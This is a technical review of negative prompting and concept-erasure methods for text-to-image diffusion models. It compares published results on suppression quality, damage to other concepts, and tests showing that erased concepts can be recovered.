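With one-dimensional data and exact probabilities, the method matched guidance towards the wanted clusters. Koulischer and colleagues then removed one class at a time from models of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). They varied the guidance strength and measured how often the forbidden class appeared, image quality (FID), and how evenly the remaining classes were represented. At the settings where forbidden images were rarest, their method beat static subtraction on both quality and balance for all four CIFAR10 classes shown.

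The evidence on text prompts is more limited. The researchers wrote five prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 that imply an object without naming it, such as "English breakfast", which usually comes with an egg. With "egg" as the negative prompt, both dynamic and ordinary negative prompting could remove the egg. With an unrelated negative prompt about a skyline, the dynamic method left the picture almost unchanged, while the ordinary method altered details such as a teacup. But the researchers chose the settings separately for each prompt and did not use a classifier to check whether the objects were gone.

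The idea also has a weakness when the unwanted concept is only part of the picture, such as an egg in a breakfast. The implicit classifier rates the picture as a whole, and a full breakfast matches "English breakfast" better than "egg". So p(c|x), and with it the push away from "egg", may stay low even when an egg is plainly visible. In *ContrastiveCFG*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the general objection that exclusion works only if p(c|x) is close to 1 for every image that shows the concept. In their tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the dynamic method failed to remove a cane from a picture of a traveller.

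Their alternative weights the subtraction by the distance d between the concept's prediction and the unconditional one:

weight = 2 / (1 + exp(τd²))

The constant τ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight is 1 when the predictions coincide, 0.54 when τd² = 1 and 0.04 when τd² = 4, so the push away from the concept fades once the image has little to do with it. No known target distribution corresponds to this rule, so it lacks the probabilistic justification that exclusion has.

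Patrick Schramowski and colleagues designed a similar, older method, Safe Latent Diffusion, to avoid unsafe images. As Koulischer and colleagues describe it, the method compares the two predictions at each location in the image and subtracts only where their difference falls below a threshold. It also starts late in sampling and carries some of the push over from one step to the next.

Chang and colleagues compared these methods on 100 pairs of ImageNet classes that are easy to confuse, such as malamutes and huskies. They generated 100 images for each pair, guiding the model towards one class and away from the other.

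| Method | Images of the wanted class | Images that avoid the unwanted class |
|---|---|---|
| Static subtraction | 49.59% | 99.96% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 83.07% | 98.86% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 77.85% | 99.45% |
| ContrastiveCFG | 91.01% | 99.32% |

Every method avoided the unwanted class almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they preserved the wanted class, which static subtraction lost in half of its images. The differences were smaller with text prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a vision-language model judged that 77.8% of ContrastiveCFG's images satisfied both prompts, compared with 77.0% for Safe Latent Diffusion, 74.8% for the dynamic method and 73.0% for static subtraction. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, Safe Latent Diffusion was slightly ahead. Static subtraction still removed too much in some cases, such as when the negative prompt "strawberries" removed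 every red fruit.

### When a negative prompt takes effect

This algebra doesn't show when during sampling the subtraction takes effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked this at each of 30 sampling steps in Stable Diffusion 2. They looked at the network's cross-attention layers, which match each patch of the image with each word of a prompt. A map of these matches shows where in the image a word is having an effect.

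The first finding is that negative prompts take effect later than positive ones. When "glasses" was in the positive prompt for a picture of a woman, the model linked the word to her face within the first four steps. When it was the negative prompt, this did not happen until the eighth. The network computes the two predictions separately from the same noisy image, and they are combined only when one is subtracted from the other. The negative prompt doesn't mention a woman, so the model can't link "glasses" to her face until the positive prompt has made her appear in the image.

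Ban and colleagues then measured the ratio of the negative word's attention strength to that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt, for ten pairs of prompts and ten starting noises. For objects, the ratio peaked around step 5 and fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives such as "ugly", it levelled off around step 10, once there was an object to describe.

They propose that removal works by cancellation. The positive prediction contains a component that would draw the object, and once the negative prediction contains the same component in the same place, subtracting the negative prediction erases it. The timing of successes and failures fits this account. In one picture, the negative prompt "potted plant" reached the right spot between steps 4 and 7, and the plant vanished. In another, it arrived only at step 8, when the plant was nearly complete, and changed little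 more than fine details.

They also found that a negative prompt can create the object it names. In one example, the positive prompt alone produced no glasses, but adding "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps produced a picture with glasses.

Ban and colleagues explain this in two stages. Early on, there is no object to cancel, so subtracting the object's pattern from a nearly uniform background leaves an imprint in its shape. The positive prediction then moves towards the object in response to the imprint. The negative prompt opposes that movement while it is on, so turning the prompt off lets the object form.

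The first stage has direct support. For five pairs of prompts, the researchers measured how much of the positive prediction pointed in the direction of the object, and found that it grew when the negative prompt was active. For the second stage, they report that noise predictions at neighbouring steps are up to 99.5% similar. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighbouring images contain mostly the same noise, so any accurate network would make similar predictions for them.

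How well a negative prompt removes an object depends on when it is switched on. Removal took about ten steps of subtraction when the prompt started at step 1, but about four when it started at step 6. When it started after step 11, the object usually stayed because its shape was already fixed. Ban and colleagues therefore used the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15 and tested this on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, listed the objects in each picture, and the researchers then used the sampler to try to regenerate the picture without one of those objects.

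Removal succeeded in 63% of cases with the negative prompt on throughout and in 54% with the shorter window, as judged by GPT-4V. (The caption to the results swaps these figures, but only this order fits the 85% ratio the paper reports between them.) The shorter window preserved the rest of the picture better in 83% of comparisons. This agrees with the earlier finding that guidance under heavy noise mainly affects layout. Dynamic Negative Guidance should produce a similar delay without a fixed window, because its estimate of p(c|x) starts low and rises only when the concept begins to form.

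### Writing the negation into the prompt

Asking for "a desk without a lamp" in the main prompt, instead of using the second text box, works badly and can be worse than not mentioning the lamp. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 200 prompts for which FLUX-dev, a widely used open model, tends to add something the prompt doesn't mention, such as a bathtub in "a bathroom". The unwanted object was absent from 14.38% of the images, but from only 3.88% when they added "without" and the object's name to the prompt.

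In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) used six models to generate more than 900,000 images from pairs of prompts, one asking for a concept and the other negating it. Automatic checkers scored the presence of the concept from 0 to 1. In over 450,000 comparisons, they found essentially no case in which the concept appeared only when the prompt negated it.

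The two results are compatible because they have different baselines. Gautam and colleagues compare "no lamp" with a request for a lamp, while Ko and colleagues compare it with a prompt that doesn't mention lamps. A "no lamp" prompt can produce lamps more often than a prompt that doesn't mention them, but no more often than one that asks for them.

On the larger benchmark, too, putting "no" in the prompt did little to suppress a concept. The main score is the concept's presence under the positive prompt minus its presence under the negated one, so a lamp that scored 0.64 when requested and 0.60 when negated would give 0.04. The three open models, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored at most 0.038, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09. These scores somewhat understate how well the models follow negation, because many concepts were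 only faintly present even when requested, which left less to suppress.

Models also have trouble with negated attributes and relations. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models with prompts such as "a non-red cup", and counted an image as correct only if it contained the cup. Nine models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%, which is surprisingly low, since a model that ignored the colour word entirely would presumably draw cups of many colours and pass fairly often. For 41.5% of failed statements, the image showed what the prompt had excluded.

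Replacing a weak text encoder may not be enough to fix a model's errors with negation. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. Negation hardly affected accuracy on spatial proximity (45.8% against 43.2%), so the size of the problem depends on what the prompt negates.

### Subtracting inside the network

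Many recent generators are trained to finish an image in one to eight steps, and ordinary negative prompts break down in them. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that the positive and negative predictions stay close over many steps because each starts from the same partly finished image, but in a single large step they imply quite different pictures. Extrapolating from one to the other then produces artefacts instead of removing an object. The delay that Ban and colleagues found probably makes matters worse, since a four-step sampler leaves little time for the negative prompt to take effect.

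Several methods therefore subtract inside the network, at the attention layers, before the two predictions diverge. Let Z⁺ be the attention output that an image patch receives from the positive prompt, and Z⁻ the output it receives from the negative prompt. The simplest method, NASA (negative-away steer attention), uses Z⁺ − φZ⁻, where φ is a strength. Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) uses Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻), then limits the length of the result and blends it with Z⁺ to keep it within the network's usual range.

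*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) adjusts the strength of the negative prompt for each image patch. Its method, value sign flip, gives each patch the words of both prompts at once but reverses the sign of what the negative words contribute. The correction is therefore strong in a patch that closely matches the negative word "umbrella" and almost zero in a patch of empty pavement.

Ko and colleagues instead remove the part of Z⁻ that points along Z⁺ before subtracting:

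new Z⁺ = Z⁺ − α · (Z⁻ − projection of Z⁻ onto Z⁺)

Suppose Z⁺ = (1, 0), Z⁻ = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 4, their setting for FLUX-dev. Plain subtraction gives (−1.4, −3.2), which reverses the wanted component. Subtracting only the part of Z⁻ orthogonal to Z⁺ gives (1, −3.2), which leaves the wanted component intact. In their comparison, images made without the projection turned to noise before the unwanted concept disappeared. They also compute Z⁻ from the positive branch's image features, so both prompts act on the same partly generated image. When they gave the negative branch separate features, handbag-shaped distortions appeared where that branch was generating a handbag.

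Their tests used the same 200 prompts, on FLUX-dev with 28 steps and on FLUX-schnell with four. A vision-language model judged whether the object was absent and rated image quality from 1 to 5. Its judgments of absence matched human labels for 91% of a sample of 120 images.

| Method | Absent, FLUX-dev | Quality, FLUX-dev | Absent, FLUX-schnell | Quality, FLUX-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.38% | 4.73 | 24.50% | 4.48 |
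| "Without X" in the prompt | 3.88% | 4.77 | 4.12% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary negative prompt | 71.12% | 3.91 | 31.38% | 2.46 |
| NASA | 66.62% | 4.29 | 66.38% | 4.07 |
| NAG | 66.62% | 4.66 | 58.25% | 4.45 |
| Value sign flip | 41.00% | 3.90 | 26.62% | 4.16 |
| Editing the finished image (Qwen-Image-Edit) | 71.75% | 4.72 | 71.62% | 4.55 |
| Orthogonal attention guidance | 86.88% | 4.63 | 85.25% | 4.39 |

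An ordinary negative prompt works on FLUX-dev but visibly lowers image quality. On the four-step model, it is barely more effective than no steering and ruins the images. The orthogonal method is the best at removing the unwanted object on both models. Participants who were asked to pick out images that lacked the object and matched the prompt accepted 71% of its images, compared with 52% of the edited images and 36% of those made with an ordinary negative prompt. The orthogonal method takes about as long as an ordinary negative prompt, which nearly doubles FLUX-dev's running time.

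The ranking of the other methods is less certain. Guo and Du found the reverse order for value sign flip and NAG on their own benchmark, which uses harder prompts, such as a bicycle without wheels. With a few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, value sign flip removed the unwanted part in 42% to 54.5% of images, depending on its settings, compared with 22% to 32% for NAG and 19.5% for the model without steering. In both papers, the researchers' own method performed best. The base models, prompts and settings also differ, so either order could be right for a particular use.

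In all their quantitative tests of NAG, Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry" and measured image quality, which improved on every few-step model they tried. This is poor evidence about negative prompts that name an object, such as "bathtub", because nothing in the wanted picture depends on blur.

### What the model keeps

These success rates come from a fairly easy test, since the user in Ko and colleagues' benchmark never asks for the unwanted object. Even so, the best method leaves it in about one image in eight. But the researchers chose scenes that FLUX-dev strongly associates with the object, so ordinary requests may fare better. The rates measure only suppression, because a negative prompt doesn't change the model, and the object returns when the user removes the negative prompt.

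A negative prompt works only if the model has retained the concept. To subtract a bathtub, the network must first predict one, in the right place and at the right stage of generation. Successful suppression with a negative prompt is therefore good evidence that the weights still encode the concept. Whoever runs the sampler can also remove the negative prompt, so it offers no protection once a developer has publicly released the weights. This is one reason researchers began training the subtraction into the weights.

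## Concept erasure by editing weights

Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Most methods do this by editing the weights. Developers could instead filter the training images and train again, but this takes a lot of computation and may remove the concept only partly. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took about 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. Version 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still generated 417.

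### Training the subtraction into the model

Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name and no images. It starts with two copies of the model and freezes one of them. At each training step, the trainable copy generates a partly denoised image from the name. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that image with the name and without it, and training moves the trainable copy's conditional prediction towards

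target = unconditional − η · (conditional − unconditional)

This is static negative guidance with strength η, trained into the weights. In the single-pixel example, the target at η = 1 is 0.6, the same as with a guidance scale of −1. After about 1,000 training steps, the edited network should produce this value in a single pass whenever it receives the name.

Ordinary guidance then amplifies the edit. If training succeeds and leaves the unconditional prediction alone, sampling at a scale of w gives

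guided prediction = unconditional − w · η · (conditional − unconditional)

where both predictions on the right are the original model's. At the common scale of 7.5, a nominal η of 1 therefore subtracts the concept 7.5 times over. The pixel's guided noise prediction becomes 1.25 and its implied clean value −0.67, compared with 0.33 for no prompt at all.

ESD has the same nominal target as static subtraction, p(x)/p(c|x)^η. A negative prompt subtracts the concept from every image, but ESD trains the model to subtract it only when the prompt names it. A prompt for a landscape should produce the same images as before, unless the edit also affects unrelated prompts.

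How much erasing a concept affects other concepts depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network. ESD-u trains all the other layers, including the self-attention layers, which help generate a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". Some later papers describe ESD-u as tuning the whole network. When the target was "Van Gogh", ESD-x removed the style mainly when the prompt named him, while ESD-u also removed traces of it from other artists' styles.

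ESD-x, the narrower edit, suits named artists. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Imitations from the unedited model averaged 3.21, those made with the artist's name as a negative prompt averaged 2.22, and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. ESD-u suits nudity better, because many prompts that lead to nude pictures never mention nudity. On the 4,703 prompts, it reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

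ESD-x thus mostly breaks the link from text to image and leaves the layers that draw the concept unchanged. ESD-u changes those layers, so it can also damage visual knowledge. But its training prompts contain only the concept's name, and the training never directly penalises the model for drawing the concept from other words.

### Rewriting cross-attention

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces training with a formula that takes less than a minute to compute. Each cross-attention layer multiplies a word's embedding c by two matrices. The resulting "key" determines which image patches respond to the word, and the "value" determines what the word contributes to them. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose a new matrix W that gives an erased word the output of a replacement word c*, while a list of preserved words keep their old outputs.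 W minimises

Σ ‖W·c − W_old·c*‖² over erased words + Σ ‖W·p − W_old·p‖² over preserved words p

Both terms are ordinary least squares, so the solution is explicit:

W = (Σ W_old·c*·cᵀ + Σ W_old·p·pᵀ) · (Σ c·cᵀ + Σ p·pᵀ)⁻¹

For an artist's name, the replacement might be "art". For nudity it is the empty prompt.

A simple case shows where the side effects come from. Suppose the edit erases one word whose embedding c has length 1, and a general penalty ρ‖W − W_old‖² takes the place of the preserved list. Solving for W and applying it to any other word q gives

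W·q = W_old·q + [(c·q)/(1 + ρ)] · (W_old·c* − W_old·c)

Every other word also moves towards the replacement, in proportion to its similarity to the erased word. With ρ = 0.1, a word with similarity 0.8 moves 73% of the distance from the erased word's old output to the replacement's, and a word with similarity 0.1 moves 9%. That distance is shorter when the replacement resembles the erased word. A list of words to preserve can hold those words in place, but similar words not on the list still move.

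UCE changes only the keys and values that a word produces. It doesn't change the weights that turn them into fur or brushstrokes, so its design nearly guarantees that the model keeps its visual knowledge. *Empty SPACE* (2026) makes the same kind of substitution with a sparse matrix.

Erasing a word's own embedding may not be enough, because a text encoder mixes information between words. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. Their method (short for mass concept erasure) works in three stages:

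1. A closed-form edit like UCE's changes the words around the target. In a prompt about an airplane, it gives them the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. The word "airplane" keeps its own keys and values for now.
2. For each concept, training fits a LoRA, a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts a larger one. The method generates eight pictures of the concept, marks where it appears in them, and trains the LoRA to weaken the word's attention in those regions.
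3. A second closed-form edit merges the LoRAs into one set of weights, because simply averaging them makes them interfere with each other.

The second stage trains mostly at low noise levels, around steps 200 to 400 of 1,000. Under heavy noise, a portrait of Bill Clinton is only a vague face, so an edit there could damage images of everyone else named Bill. The method can erase up to 100 concepts at once. It affects more of the text than UCE does, but like UCE it changes only the key and value matrices, which link the text to the image.

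### Lowering the concept's likelihood

Gradient ascent works on visual knowledge more directly. It trains the model to increase its noise-prediction error on pictures of the concept, which makes such pictures less likely under the model. Because the error can grow without limit, this training has no natural stopping point. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used 500 generated pictures per concept and stopped after 60 steps, or after 10 for two of their concepts, to limit damage to the rest of the model.

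Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, take a less direct route. They first train the model to draw the concept better, using pictures with an empty caption. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector, and they subtract a multiple m of it from the original:

edited weights = original − m · (fine-tuned − original)

With an empty caption, the edit doesn't depend on particular wording. Choosing m is harder, because a small value suppresses the concept only when the prompt names it, and a large one harms unrelated pictures. Pham and colleagues search for varied text embeddings that make the original model draw the concept, then look for an m that suppresses it for these embeddings without harming other pictures too much. Leaving some blocks of the network unedited can improve this trade-off, although the best blocks to leave differ between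 concepts.

After gradient ascent or task-vector edits, the concept's name may still steer the model to the same region, where the model can no longer draw the concept well and produces something nearby instead. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues generated images that fit this account. As they strengthened the edits, these two methods tended to converge on a consistent substitute, while ESD gave more varied images, closer to what the model draws without a prompt.

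A recent method specifies the substitute in advance. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, pair each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, such as the same scene with clothing added. They add noise to the original picture and train the network to predict the noise that would lead to the edited copy:

target = (z − √α · edited copy) / √(1 − α)

The network learns this target for both its conditional and unconditional predictions, so the edit also applies to generation without a prompt. If both predictions match the target, guidance has no difference between them to amplify on these pictures. Another loss keeps the network's predictions on the edited copies close to the original model's.

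### Suppressing features during sampling

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to erase a concept without changing the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The simplest approach is to find the features that respond to the unwanted concept and subtract their contributions whenever those features activate.

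Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, point out that features overlap, so subtracting one also weakens others. Their method first finds which harmless features shift most when the sensitive ones are removed. It then leaves out of the subtraction any part that lies along those harmless features. If the sensitive direction is (1, 0.5) and the harmless feature lies along (0, 1), the method subtracts only (1, 0). The weakness is that whatever the two share stays in the model's activations, including any part that helps to draw the unwanted concept.

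The suppression happens at inference. It weakens the link between the prompt and the image without removing any of the model's visual knowledge, and anyone who controls the sampler can turn it off, just as they can remove a negative prompt.

### Damage to other concepts

To measure damage, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used ESD-u to erase ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, one at a time, and had a classifier label 500 pictures of every class. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues later repeated the test with UCE.

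| Model | Erased class recognised | Other nine classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

The averages combine very different results for individual classes. Erasing "French horn" with ESD-u lowered accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%, though none of them is a musical instrument. Erasing "church" left recognisable churches in 54.2% of pictures, because the edit often removed only details such as crosses.

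Stronger subtraction erases only a little more of the concept. With "nudity" as the target, raising the subtraction strength η from 1 to 3 to 10 increased the share of nude images removed from 83% to 88% to 92%, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% to 34%.

Methods that lower a concept's likelihood damage other concepts more than methods that redirect its name. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, and measured accuracy on the concepts they had not erased. Accuracy was 75.0% after UCE, 71.3% after ESD-x, 70.4% after ESD-u, 60.4% after task vectors and 52.2% after gradient ascent. ESD-u did better here than in the original test, perhaps because Lu and colleagues trained it for only 200 steps.

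Erasing many concepts at once is harder. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. With 100 erased, FID on ordinary captions was 15.1, close to the original model's 14.5. With 500 erased, FID was 72.4, and the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 21.1. The list always had 1,000 names, so the number of constraints can't explain the collapse. The more likely cause is the number of names the edit redirected.

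### Choosing what to draw instead

Much of the damage depends on which concept replaces the erased one. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. They trained the model to treat one concept as another, then generated 500 pictures of each concept and counted how often the right label was among a classifier's top five predictions.

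Erasing "English springer" by mapping it to the empty prompt badly degraded images of the other dogs but had little effect on most other concepts. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had generated these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so weakly learned concepts may be the most fragile. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector".

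The researchers then varied the replacement:

- A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least.
- A close relative, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer", preserved other concepts best among the replacements that did erase the target.
- An unrelated concept did about as much damage as the empty prompt.

This ordering matches the UCE formula, in which the outputs for other words change less when the replacement's output is close to the original one. Bui and colleagues built Adaptive Guided Erasure on these results. It searches during training for the replacement concept, or mixture of concepts, that the edit disturbs most, which favours closely related concepts. The replacement's prediction must also differ from the erased concept's, which rules out synonyms. For "nudity", the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

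They compared it with earlier methods by erasing five of the ten ImageNet classes at once and checking the other five. They computed FID and CLIP score using 30,000 everyday captions from COCO.

| Method | Erased classes absent | Other classes recognised | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0% | 78.0% | 16.1 | 26.4 |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 17.9 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% | 19.1 | 21.4 |
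| MACE | 99.3% | 47.4% | 16.9 | 24.9 |
| Adaptive Guided Erasure | 98.1% | 73.6% | 16.1 | 26.0 |

Adaptive Guided Erasure recovers most of the lost accuracy and erases almost as well. The older methods also damaged the five preserved classes, which have little in common with the erased ones, so the finding that damage stays local needs qualifying. Erasing several concepts together probably spreads the damage, and the earlier test's top-five measure was more forgiving than the top-one measure used here.

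### What the benchmarks miss

General image quality is a poor guide to this damage. In that comparison, MACE's FID rose only from 16.1 to 16.9, while accuracy on the preserved classes fell by 31 points. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, explain that most COCO captions have little to do with the erased concept, so tests based on them miss damage to neighbouring concepts. They propose testing concepts with a similar shape or context, such as cameras when guns have been erased.

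FID can improve while a model gets worse at following prompts. In Xiang and colleagues' 2026 tests of models with Van Gogh's style erased, MACE lowered FID from 14.0 to 12.4 but also lowered the CLIP score from 26.6 to 23.5. ESD scored 14.5 on FID and 25.9 on CLIP, and VisualErase scored 14.7 and 26.5.

Published figures for the same method also vary widely. After erasing nudity with UCE, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues measured an FID of 14.8, Bui and colleagues 16.0, and Shi and colleagues 22.9. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to erase all ten object classes together, the CLIP score fell by only 0.3, but it fell by 5.0 when Bui and colleagues erased five. Differences in replacement words and lists of concepts to preserve could explain much of this variation, so a method's ranking in any one paper may not be reliable.

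Shi and colleagues counted 5 detections of nudity with OrthoEraser, compared with 646 for the unedited model, 121 for ESD and 186 for UCE, and OrthoEraser's CLIP score was almost unchanged. They also report an FID of 1.15, against 16.64 for the best earlier method. But they define FID as the distance from the original model's images, and the earlier methods' values look like distances from real photographs. UCE's own paper reports an FID of 1.82 against the original model's images, so OrthoEraser's advantage in FID is probably small.

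### Newer architectures

Nearly all these numbers come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Current generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 replace its U-Net with a transformer and predict a velocity instead of the noise. They also process words and image patches in shared attention layers, which makes the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u less clear.

The methods carry over to other models to different degrees. ESD's target works for velocities, as the guidance formula does, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that adds a penalty on attention to the concept's words. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds that UCE applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections, but excludes MACE for models that generate images piece by piece, because MACE's training relies on a diffusion schedule. *Mosaic* (2026) had to adapt MACE for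 a diffusion transformer by applying its merging formula to the transformer's linear layers. Shi and colleagues also tested OrthoEraser on FLUX.1 Dev. The side effects measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 could be larger or smaller in these models, because the edited layers and the text encoders differ.

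## Tests of whether an erased concept is gone

Nearly all the success rates in the previous section come from prompts that name or describe the erased concept, so they measure suppression. To test whether the concept is also gone from the model, researchers can keep the prompt but start from a half-finished picture, add noise during sampling, alter the network's internal activations, or train the weights further. Erased concepts often come back under these conditions, but this is weaker evidence that the concept was still in the model when the test itself supplied more of it.

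### Finishing another model's picture

Lu and colleagues distinguish edits that make a model avoid a concept from edits that destroy it, and they predict different effects. If an edit only steers the prompt elsewhere, the model should still draw the concept when given a cue other than the prompt, which should not happen if the concept has been destroyed. Destroying a concept should also harm other concepts more, because making one kind of picture improbable tends to make similar pictures improbable too.

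They tested this with seven erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, on the ten objects and three art styles mentioned earlier, which include churches, golf balls and the style of Van Gogh. Five of the methods are UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u, task vectors and gradient ascent. The other two, RECE and STEREO, also search for inputs that bring the concept back. RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's on the embeddings that still produce the concept, while STEREO first collects such inputs and then trains the model against them.

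In the completion test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 sampling steps to start a picture of the erased concept, and the edited model runs the rest. The table shows the share of these pictures in which a classifier detected the concept. The last column shows the share of pictures of other concepts that the classifier recognised. The extra-noise column is from a test described below.

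| Method | Ordinary prompt | Finishing after 5 steps | Finishing after 10 steps | Extra noise, best of 24 | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
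| Task vectors | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

The original model scored 78% when it finished its own pictures. With a ten-step start, the model edited with UCE scored 62.1%, even though UCE looks successful under ordinary prompts. The model edited with gradient ascent scored only 3.2%, but gradient ascent also harmed other concepts, as already noted.

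Thus, the methods that spare other concepts mostly leave the erased concept recoverable. One exception is STEREO, which did about as much damage as gradient ascent, yet the concept returned in 21.2% of pictures. Lu and colleagues also ran each method at essentially one strength, so their results don't show that every thorough edit must do damage.

General damage can't explain gradient ascent's low score, since the same models still drew other concepts correctly about half the time. But a low score need not mean that the model has lost the concept. For example, gradient ascent can spoil pictures of churches without spoiling those of other buildings only if the network still distinguishes the two. A model trained without pictures of churches would presumably complete a half-formed church using what it had learned from other buildings. A model trained to avoid churches may do worse, which would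 make the concept look more thoroughly erased than if the model had never learned it.

### Filling a gap and adding noise

The inpainting test masks the middle of a picture of the concept and has the edited model fill it in. Classifier accuracy differs little between the methods, ranging from 61.7% for gradient ascent to 69.1% for UCE and ESD-x, compared with 77.7% for the original model. The mask is 225 pixels square in a picture 512 pixels square, which leaves about four-fifths of the picture visible. Because the classifier is applied to the whole picture, it may well recognise a church from the unmasked part.

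CLIP similarity inside the hole is a better measure. It was 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. One test is evidently not enough to rank these methods. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent here, although it was much worse at suppressing the concept in the completion test. Task vectors resisted most of the other tests, yet the model still filled the hole in Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably.

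Of the tests Lu and colleagues compared, automated searches for unusual inputs were the most effective overall, although others sometimes worked when those searches failed.

The noise test needs no such search. It adds extra random noise after each denoising step so that sampling can leave the path set by the edit. Lu and colleagues generated 24 versions of each picture with different amounts of noise and kept the one CLIP rated closest to the concept. The concept appeared in 21.9% of the selected pictures for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x.

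Ordinary noise is enough to produce much of this effect. With the deterministic DDIM sampler, the edited models almost never generated the concept. With a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the concept appeared in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. Users choose between these samplers for ordinary reasons such as speed. A developer who checks an edited model with only a deterministic sampler can therefore overestimate how well the edit suppresses the concept.

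### Restoring activations from the original model

Another test restores the internal signals that the edit removed. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this with sparse autoencoders in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, and call their method SAE-Audit. They gave the original model pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement, to find which autoencoder features respond to the cat. From the features whose response the edit had weakened, they built a direction using the original model's average values, and added it to the edited model's activations. They used the same direction for every prompt and tested it on scenes not used to derive it. A control direction puts the same values on randomly chosen features.

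The study crosses 13 concepts with six erasure methods, which makes 78 combinations. In 11 of them, the edited model still drew the concept too often for a test of recovery to make sense. This table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found the concept, for some of the rest:

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
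| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |

Random directions never brought back cats under UCE, and their highest recovery rate anywhere in this table was 6%. Shi, Wei and colleagues count a concept as recovered if its rate is at least 20 points above the random control and the difference is statistically significant. They recovered the concept in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in 14 of the 39 involving styles, copyrighted characters or logos.

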